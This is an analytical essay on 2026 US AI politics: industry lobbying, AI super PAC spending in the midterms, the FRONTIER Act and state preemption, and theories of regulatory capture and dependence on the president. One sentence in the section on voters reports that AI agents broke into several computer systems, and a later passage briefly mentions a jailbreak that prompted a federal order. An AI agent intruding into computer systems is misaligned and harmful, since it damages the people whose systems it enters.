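Opponents of a bill need to stop it at only one stage, so a divided industry can still block legislation. Even while Anthropic lobbied for the bill, investors and chip makers could look for an ally in a committee, or for 41 senators to block it with a filibuster. They might not need either, because Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and on the day he signed the accord he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. If a strict bill fails because of him, its failure will be weak evidence that lobbying works.

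Division does weaken the industry's claim to expertise. When an investor tells congressional staff that no one can test models before release, they can now ask Anthropic, which does. Sympathetic legislators also get help drafting bills, which is how Hall and Deardorff expect lobbying to work. The number of companies that object seems to matter more than whether all of them do. In California, SB 53 became law with Anthropic's support and without open opposition from OpenAI. The stricter SB 1047 had also divided the industry, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it and the governor vetoed it.

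Disagreement can also stall a bill that much of the industry accepts. Cimino said some members of Congress would not support a safety law unless it limited state rules. Mowshowitz feared that Congress would use Anthropic's draft to limit those rules in its last weeks under Republican control. Supporters of federal regulation argued over whether Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act, and Congress had passed neither by early December.

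## November 2026: the midterm elections and the new Congress

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 they had at least 259 of the 435 seats in the next House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Republicans had 173 and 44, which left three House seats undecided. The AI super PACs had raised money to shape this Congress, but they stayed out of most of the close races that decided control of it.

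### Why the money held back

In July, Axios reported that the AI committees' biggest spending might still be to come. One of them, Leading the Future, had $31 million ready at the time. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge calculated from federal filings that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

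In September, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife also dropped their plan to give the network a second $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. OpenAI employees who wanted stricter AI regulation had criticized the couple, newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* reported. NDTV Profit traces the employees' anger to the network's campaign against Alex Bores in New York's June primary.

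Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in mid-October that he would not give again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. His gift had been a small part of the budget, but the network wanted allies in both parties and had lost its best evidence of Democratic support. Also in October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

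Critics of the industry blamed the retreat on public anger. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers and AI they had not asked for. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, thought candidates no longer wanted the network's support. Leading the Future pulled back because it considered money more effective in primaries, where ads can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Kalla and Broockman's research supports that view, since it found that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on votes in general elections.

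The two camps' budgets help distinguish between these explanations. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's count of spending up to October 20. Leading the Future had put about $8 million of its $34 million into general elections, or 24 percent. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards had put in $6.9 million of $39 million, or 18 percent. If public anger at the industry had driven the retreat, the groups with the more popular message should have kept spending, but they put a smaller share into general elections. However, Public First, the largest of them, had nearly emptied its super PACs by the end of June, so it may have been short of money. Public anger better explains why Leading the Future lost donors than where it spent the money it had.

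The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign and says it will spend again in 2028. It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules.

### What the win rates hide

Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported (85 percent) won seats in Congress, as did 10 of the 17 Public First supported (59 percent). NDTV Profit published these counts at the end of election week, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. Winning both would raise Leading the Future's success rate to 90 percent.

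These figures reflect the groups' choice of candidates more than the effect of their spending. If 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were certain to win and the other eight had even chances, the expected number of winners would be 44 even if the network's ads changed nothing. That is slightly more than the network can have had.

A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost.

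A success rate also counts every race equally, however much a committee spent on it. According to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), safe bets made up 61 percent of the contests that crypto and AI committees entered but only 18 percent of their spending. White thinks the committees back safe candidates to buy or reward loyalty as well as to improve their record. The pattern also fits Chamon and Kaplan's theory.

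### The contested races

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, listed the competitive races that news organizations had called by November 4. The table uses the AI spending figures from that list and adds Montana's 1st district and Florida's 25th. The figures include money that committees spent in the primaries of candidates who later had close general elections.

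| Race | AI money for the Republican | AI money for the opponent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future and an allied committee) | None listed | Democrat |
| Montana 1st | More than $500,000 for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | More than $1 million against Flint (Guardrails Alliance) | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Leading the Future) | $612,000 against Buckhout (Guardrails Alliance) | Democrat |
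| Florida 25th | $1.6 million for Scott Singer or against a primary rival (Public First) | $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future) | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Public First) | None listed | Democrat |
| Colorado 8th | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (You Can Push Back) | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | None listed | Republican |
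| Michigan Senate | About $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future) | None listed | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | None listed | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Alliance for a Better Future) | None listed | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Alliance for a Better Future) | None listed | Democrat |

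Guardrails Alliance, which calls itself a group of workers and activists, campaigns for stronger AI rules. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran a Kansas ad that promoted AI and warned about left-wing plans to regulate it.

In these competitive races, Leading the Future won one of four and Public First won two of four, although Leading the Future had the better overall record. The numbers are too small to rank the two networks. Party was a much better guide to the results, as Democrats won ten of the 11 races, whichever AI camp had backed the Republican. Moskowitz won with money from the side that wants lighter rules, while Marques lost with money from the side that wants tighter ones.

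Graham's defeat was the industry's most embarrassing. Trump had picked her for a seat in a state he carried by 18 points in 2024, and she lost to Annie Andrews, taking 46.5 percent of the vote. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future, joined the race in the final weeks, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). Estimates of total spending by industry-linked committees run from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on which ones are counted.

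The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews a line of attack. But it went to South Carolina because the seat already looked endangered, and committees that support struggling candidates will often lose even if their ads work. A fund's win-loss record can therefore understate its influence in contested races and overstate it in safe ones.

Flint and Buckhout are poor examples of the network's failure for another reason. White records that the money for Buckhout went into her primary, which she won. Flint won Montana's Republican primary by 30 points after $877,000 worth of ads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). If the network's aim was to choose the Republican nominee, it succeeded in both districts, even though both candidates lost in November.

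### Beside crypto and Elon Musk

AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, by White's count on election day. About $50 million of that helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans, and the Bores race accounts for much of the difference. NDTV Profit reports higher totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, though the second figure comes from Public First itself. Those totals probably include spending outside federal races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent to support Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida.

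Fairshake spent $166 million, about twice as much as all the AI committees in White's count. Elon Musk, whose companies include the frontier developer xAI, spent more than $445 million, over five times as much as those committees. He put $205 million of it into Texas, where the Republican Ken Paxton lost the Senate race to James Talarico, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Counting Musk would make AI by far the largest industry spender in the campaign. But he spent heavily to elect Republicans, while the AI committees looked for allies in both parties, so his spending is better evidence of one owner's political commitment than of the industry's.

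Fairshake's result matters to AI because Leading the Future copied its method. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate, and he won. The threat of such spending had already stopped working on many Democrats, who helped defeat a September vote to advance the Clarity Act, the industry's main bill, according to CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*. Legislators who watched Ohio have less reason to fear Leading the Future, which is smaller and has a less popular cause, though they may still remember that Bores lost.

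### What voters said about AI

Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. In the same poll, 56 percent considered AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their choice. In June, AI had ranked low among issues in the Blue Rose Research survey, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's, Fortune (2026) reported.

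Part of the change is real, because AI agents broke into several computer systems over the summer and local fights over data centers spread. Much of it comes from how the questions were asked. People answering a ranking question have to weigh AI against prices and health care, while exit poll respondents could call any number of subjects a major factor. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, which raise worries about electricity bills. The 56 percent shows that AI had become a common concern, but it doesn't measure how many votes AI changed, since a voter who was always going to vote Democratic could truthfully say that AI mattered to her.

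In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, while 32 percent wanted development to continue. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three-quarters said that support from AI super PACs would make them less inclined to back a candidate, the news site Arab48 reported. People often overstate how much such information would affect their vote, and few voters know who paid for an ad. Still, the poll gave candidates good reason to refuse the help.

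The ballot measures are better evidence because voters made binding choices without party labels. They rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, and Truthdig's *AI’s No-Good, Very Bad Election*, an opinion article, puts the number of referendums at nearly 50. Such votes usually happen where opponents have already organized, so the results overstate national opposition. The measures also concern land, water and power, and a resident who votes against a nearby data center may have no view on how OpenAI tests its models.

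Some causes backed by technology fortunes fared better with voters. On election night, California's Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth, looked headed for defeat. Its opponents, including Google co-founder Sergey Brin, had raised more than $375 million and outspent its supporters 250 to 1.

### AI or the national swing

AI cannot have caused all of the Republican losses in 2026. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war with Iran. Campaign spending generally failed to help Republicans. The Senate Leadership Fund, which works to elect Republican senators, spent more than $558 million and lost its five most important races.

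Campaign messages are part of the evidence that AI mattered in the midterms. Democrats in more than 130 federal and state races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report that Truthdig cites. Campaigns test their messages, so they probably had evidence that the ads worked. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that her party's promise to "beat China" on AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to.

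Republicans backed by the pro-regulation network mostly lost, however, which suggests that AI did not decide many races on its own. If it had, candidates' positions on AI should have mattered within each party, and these Republicans should have survived more often. One race in Los Angeles is a possible exception. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Because both candidates were Democrats, the money or the issue could more easily have affected the result.

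This comparison would miss any harm AI did to all Republicans. Voters who blamed Trump for siding with technology companies might have punished his whole party, including candidates who disagreed with him, and that effect would appear as part of the national swing. Comparing the swing in counties with and without planned data centers would be a better test. On the present evidence, AI made a bad year somewhat worse for Republicans, and Democrats would very likely have won the House even if AI had not been an issue.

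The election more clearly changed who will write the laws. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, and so did Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 AI act. Public First supported both. The winners Leading the Future backed may be less useful to it. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its largest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after the election. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money.

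### From a three-year ban to a federal floor

The change in bargaining power soon appeared in the main House bill on AI safety. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Federal duties, which state attorneys general could enforce, would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

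In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers would also have to explain how they protect model weights and handle the risks of using models internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

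The June draft replaced the state laws it suspended with federal duties, which addressed the main complaint about the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025. Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, still called the draft a "generational mistake". He argued that it turned the existing minimum requirements into a maximum, so states could not respond to new dangers while the federal rules stayed the same. His advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

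On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would require developers to report AI incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing the safety of their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". In June the secretary, Howard Lutnick, had relied on export law for a similar power when he made Anthropic withdraw two models. The bill would tie such orders to a standard written by Congress, but unlike Anthropic's draft bill, it would not make the secretary go to a judge first.

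The bill kept the three-year preemption. On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Politico reported that Trahan was switching the bill to floor preemption, which would override only weaker state laws. Her new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

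The election was probably the main cause of this change. Trahan had to offer something for Republican votes in a Republican House, but from January she will need none there. She had been under pressure over preemption since before the June draft, though, so the result may have freed her to do what she already preferred. For the companies that had spent 18 months trying to stop state AI laws, floor preemption is close to a defeat, because New York and California could keep adding stricter rules. The rewritten bill could also lose Republican votes that it would still need in the Senate.

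At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, said that companies wanted the same rules across the country, not preemption for its own sake. A federal floor would not give them uniform rules. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had defied the White House over his own AI bill, objected to the three-year version of preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He wants Washington to deal with catastrophic risks and states to keep control of issues such as fraud and children's safety. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

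### The votes a law would need

Unless the FRONTIER Act passes by early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again in the new Congress. The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need at each step if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None |
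| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

The ranges reflect the three unsettled House seats. Overriding a veto would take votes from about one in six House Republicans and one in four Republican senators. Democrats could get around the Senate's 60-vote threshold by putting a tax on AI companies in a budget bill, as Republicans tried to do with the 2025 moratorium. The president could veto that bill too.

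Supporters of a bill to regulate AI need at least four of the 44 Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and those four may not be hard to find. Josh Hawley of Missouri, for example, has joined the Democrat Chris Murphy on a bill that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. If Trump vetoes a bill, its supporters need eleven Republicans to reach the 67 votes that override him, which is much harder because those senators would have to defy a president of their own party. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told supporters of regulation that no bill can pass "without 60 votes in the Senate". The companies' standing with Trump protects them more than that threshold does, for as long as he remains willing to use the veto.

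Some AI issues already draw large majorities in the Senate. On November 9 it voted 73 to 25, more than two-thirds of those voting, to take up a bill that changes federal permitting and directs regulators to protect households from the electricity costs of data centers, though some senators may have wanted the faster permits and others the protection from higher bills.

House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both want the annual defense bill to limit chip exports, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia is the main target. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its board to take back Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. But they may not be able to protect the company from the defense bill. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, and that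 was his veto of a defense bill.

From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena executives and internal documents, which does not require Trump's signature. Senator Ed Markey wrote on election night that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" to print all the subpoenas. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, though some incoming chairs were lobbying to keep the subject in their own committees.

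State governments also gained room to act. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In Republican-controlled Utah, Fiefia plans to bring back his bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents.

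## December 2026: arm's length, captured or dependent on the president?

Arm's-length regulation, regulatory capture and presidential dependence each seem to describe part of the AI companies' relationship with government. After the midterm elections, the companies' best protection against strict federal law was Donald Trump's veto, which suggests they depend on him. California's regulation of the same companies under a published statute looks like arm's-length regulation, while the accord they signed at the White House in September looks more like capture, because it requires only promises from them. Comparing what each description predicts with what happened can show which part of the relationship it explains.

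### What each description predicts

The three descriptions differ on who writes the rules, whether those rules apply equally, whether a company can refuse the state, and whether penalties depend on law or favor.

Under arm's-length regulation, legislators and agencies write the rules in public after hearing every side. A rule that applies to OpenAI also applies to any other company that does the same thing. A company can turn down a government contract and lose only that contract. Penalties follow a published standard, and a court can overturn them.

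If the industry has captured policy, companies supply the wording of rules or persuade officials to drop them. Diluted rules would apply to everyone because they require so little, while rules that serve as an entry barrier would burden smaller rivals most. Companies could safely refuse the state's demands, because a captured government would seldom insist on anything they dislike and would rarely punish them, even where the law allowed it.

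If companies depend on the president, he and a few advisers decide cases one at a time, often without a published rule. Two companies that behave alike may get different treatment. A company that refuses the government can lose far more than the contract in dispute, and a penalty can disappear after a meeting that goes well.

A favor from the president is consistent with both capture and dependence, because in either case the company gets what it asked for. The difference shows when a company refuses a demand or loses the president's goodwill. A captured government would back down, while a president on whom companies depend could punish the company for refusing.

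The table applies the four questions to the main episodes since 2023. The last column is a judgment, and some of the cases are close.

| Episode | Who set the terms | Same terms for all? | Could a company refuse? | Basis of any penalty | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Biden's officials and the companies | Yes, for signatories | Yes | None | Weak-rule capture, unproven |
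| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Legislators, until the governor's veto | Yes, above a size threshold | Not if it had become law | Never in force | Weak-rule capture in part |
| Nvidia's chip sales to China, 2025–26 | Trump, after bargaining with Jensen Huang | AMD got the same price | Only by giving up the sales | A negotiated payment | Presidential dependence |
| Failed bans on state AI laws, 2025 | Congress | Yes | Nothing to refuse | None | Arm's length |
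| Trump's order against state AI laws, 2025 | Trump and his advisers | Yes | Nothing to refuse | Aimed at states, not companies | Weak-rule capture, with little effect |
| California's SB 53 and Connecticut's SB 5 | State legislators | Yes, above set thresholds | No | Published law | Arm's length |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislators, then the governor's rewrite | Yes, above a size threshold | No | Published law, with lower fines | Arm's length, perhaps diluted by capture |
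| Colorado's rewritten AI act | The governor's working group and legislators | Yes | No | Published law | Arm's length, perhaps diluted by capture |
| AI super PACs, 2025–26 | Voters | No rule made | Nothing to refuse | None | Attempted capture |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, 2026 | Pete Hegseth and Trump | No | Only by losing federal business | Two statutes, one of them misused, a court found | Presidential dependence |
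| Early-access order, June 2026 | Trump, after David Sacks objected to a stronger version | Yes | Yes, on paper | None | Weak-rule capture in part |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Commerce Department | No, OpenAI received a request | No | Export law, with no published standard | Presidential dependence |
| Talks on public stakes, 2026 | Trump and the companies, in private | Undecided | Unclear | None so far | Presidential dependence |
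| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and the companies | Only for the six signatories | Yes | None | Weak-rule capture, unproven |
| Federal safety bills, 2026 | Congress, with a draft from Anthropic | Undecided | Undecided | Not in force | Too early to say |

The rows closest to presidential dependence all concern decisions that the executive branch took or discussed without asking Congress. The rows closest to arm's length concern legislatures. Rows labeled "capture" only resemble it, because the evidence in no row meets Carpenter and Moss's full standard of proof. Counting the rows under each label would be misleading because they differ too much in importance. The full ban on Anthropic threatened billions of dollars of revenue, while the 2023 commitments cost their signatories little.

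### The academic case for capture

The strongest academic case for capture is *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026). It lists 27 mechanisms through which companies can bend regulation, in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure on other companies, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. The researchers searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms. They drew 25 at random from their own collection. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025.

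Two researchers labeled each article separately and then resolved their disagreements. They recorded 249 instances across 89 of the 100 articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Officials repeated the industry's arguments so often that the researchers added this to their list of mechanisms.

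The researchers state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs, so this finding does not show that companies have captured nearly nine-tenths of AI policy. In the University of Edinburgh's summary, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they add that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power.

News articles are also a poor sample of regulation because journalists look for conflict and don't cover a company that quietly files its safety plan with California. The study's results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively.

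The labels were also hard to apply. Before discussion, the two annotators chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They corrected clear mistakes by talking through their disagreements, but another pair might have settled the close cases differently.

Some of the mechanisms are not capture by the stricter definition, including two of the most frequent, ignoring existing laws and stretching their meaning. A company that breaks a copyright law has not captured the legislators who passed it. Companies may break laws because they expect weak enforcement, as Birhane and colleagues could reply, but an article about a violation seldom shows why a regulator was lenient. The study is most useful as a list of channels to investigate.

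Testimony is one of those channels. Leach found that after industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI to American values, several senators took up the idea. Richard Blumenthal suggested that using AI might count as protected free expression. He also proposed a licensing body for powerful models, so a senator could adopt some of the industry's language and still want strict rules.

The best recent evidence of capture comes from the enforcement of chip controls. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues describe. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. By May 2026 the department had also approved sales of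 nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company.

None of this proves that Nvidia weakened enforcement, since agencies transfer cases for ordinary reasons and Trump himself had decided to reopen the chip trade. But the timing gives congressional investigators a specific event to examine, and questioning officials and requesting documents could bring them much closer to proof than counting news stories.

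### What companies tell regulators

When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for advice, anyone can send written comments. Well-funded companies can gain the advantage by swamping the agency with technical material, a process the legal scholar Wendy Wagner named "information capture". In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments and compared them across different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

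Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while universities cited 2.4 times as many and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, and the authors think this may be because companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

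Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture, which contradicts a common assumption about the industry's advantage. But the study counts sources, which doesn't show who persuaded the regulators. An agency might learn more from a company's description of its own unpublished tests than from ten academic papers. Many of the proposals have not led to rules, so the researchers could not compare comments with results. They cite earlier research on other subjects that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

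Public comments also matter only when an agency asks for them. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter ordering it to withdraw its models, and Trump negotiated the September accord with chief executives. Companies that can reach the president have little need to persuade an agency through public comments.

### The case for arm's length

The state owns no frontier developer, and each developer still chooses its own managers and research. This independence is the most visible feature of arm's-length regulation, but it is weak evidence for it, because companies could also stay private under capture or dependence on the president.

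State laws are much better evidence. California's SB 53 and Connecticut's SB 5 match all four predictions, and both became law over trade groups' objections. Colorado's rewritten law shows that the same public process can produce weaker rules.

The courts have also limited the president's power over companies. Anthropic sued the administration on March 9, 2026, naming the Department of War and 17 other federal departments and agencies, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). It won that case in August, which a firm entirely dependent on the president's goodwill could not have done. But its defeat in the D.C. Circuit and its 18 days without its best models show that courts protect a company only if it can survive until the judgment and the statute does not favor the government.

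Outside evaluators add less independence than the courts do. Anthropic and OpenAI have given them access by agreement, so the companies decide who gets it and on what terms. The evaluators can find out whether a company is breaking its promises, but they cannot order it to stop.

### Uneven treatment

Presidential dependence best explains why the government has treated similar companies so differently. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a label the government had historically reserved for Chinese- or Russian-owned companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, reports Anthropic's reply that the jailbreak behind the June order amounted to asking the model to find security flaws in computer code, an ability "widely available from other models". If so, the order singled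 out one developer for something its rivals were selling. The government has not published its own account.

Donations do not reliably predict Trump's favor. The Brockmans' $25 million did not spare OpenAI in June. Trump signed the September accord with Anthropic, which had made no such gift, while the Pentagon still excluded the company. His goodwill matters a great deal, but companies cannot easily predict what will win it, so even those he likes have difficulty planning.

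### The president and Nvidia's board

In November 2026 Trump used his influence to save a favored executive's job. On October 29 The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The two are not related. China has denied the allegation. The attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion.

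IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* reports that Jensen Huang admitted an affair and that Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on November 11. On November 17 the chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back, but five days later they voted unanimously to do so.

Trump took credit for the reversal, telling CNBC, "I convinced them." Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* reports that Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped persuade the directors. Semafor reported that Trump had dialed into a board meeting, but he did not confirm this.

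Mollman reports in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the board said input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that Huang posed no security risk. The FBI and the board's own committee were still investigating.

Trump was probably not the only cause. Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value, and thousands of people had signed a petition for Huang's return. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School attributed the pressure on the directors to both the share price and the president (Boyle, Green and Trentmann, *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump*). But Trump said the directors had asked for assurances about national security, and only the government could give those. The government's help was therefore probably necessary, even if not sufficient.

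Critics have pointed to Trump's financial interest in Nvidia. He held between $12.5 million and $58 million of its stock at the end of 2025. If that holding had not changed, the 31 percent rise in Nvidia's shares on the day of the announcement would have added about $4 million to $18 million to its value. The White House says that outside managers run his portfolio and that he cannot direct it. Nvidia had also given $25 million to the White House ballroom, according to Mint's *American state capitalism helped produce the Nvidia scandal*.

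On December 3 Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice after his resignation to ask about his family. The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reports that Huang did not believe Trump expected anything in return. Trump gave his own reasons for his conduct, including the fall in AI stocks and the fear that a Chinese firm would hire Huang. Since Trump has long treated the stock market as a verdict on his presidency, those reasons could explain his conduct without a motive of personal profit.

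Nvidia's directors were supposed to decide independently who should run the company, but they gave way when Trump came to Huang's rescue. Huang had courted Trump, so the episode could be called capture, but a president who can help to restore one chief executive can also try to remove another, as Trump did at Intel in 2025. John Coffee of Columbia Law School said Nvidia seemed to have a board run "out of the hip pocket of the White House", and his colleague Jeffrey Gordon calls Trump's way of dealing with companies "Presidentialism".

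Trump's support did not extend to Nvidia's whole business. While Huang was out of office, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. On the day Nvidia announced his return, the department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist. Republican senators joined Democrats in attacking Huang at the December hearing. Their committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not testify voluntarily on December 17, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

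### State capitalism, corporatism or cronyism

Several scholars see the administration's dealings with AI companies as part of a wider change in the American economy. In *State Capitalism in America*, Sandler argues that the government plays three roles towards individual firms. It is an investor when it buys shares in Intel, a broker when it arranges deals such as the sale of TikTok, and a "rentier" when it charges for permission to do business, as it did with Nvidia's sales to China. Sandler warns that it would take on a fourth role, the "thug", if it acted outside the law. He accepts many of the administration's aims and wants Congress to write rules for such interventions. By that reasoning, companies depend on the president because these rules are lacking, and the state could own shares in AI companies and still deal with them at arm's length if the rules existed.

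Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the interventions themselves. In *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (2026), he contrasts them with older subsidies, which were broad and often authorized by law, and which recipients could refuse. He argues that under Trump, government stakes and payments have followed threats to block a takeover, turn the public against a company's managers or ban its exports. Lincicome counted permanent stakes in 12 companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, put the total at 40 by November 2026.

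The economist Joseph Stiglitz prefers the term "crony capitalism". His column in Pearls and Irritations, *Trump is replacing capitalism with cronyism*, compares Anthropic's treatment with that of Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder whom the Chinese government punished after he criticized its regulators. The comparison illustrates the danger of offending a ruler, but Anthropic could sue its government and won one of its two cases. Stiglitz also thinks the June order on early access reflects the influence of technology billionaires, so his account combines capture with dependence.

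Angela Merkel's government in Germany promoted the country's exporters abroad and defended them against sanctions. Edward Fishman, a former sanctions official in the Obama administration, told Mint that Trump's government looks more like Merkel's than like earlier American ones. This milder kind of state capitalism, in which the state helps its companies sell, fits the reopening of the chip trade better than it fits the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

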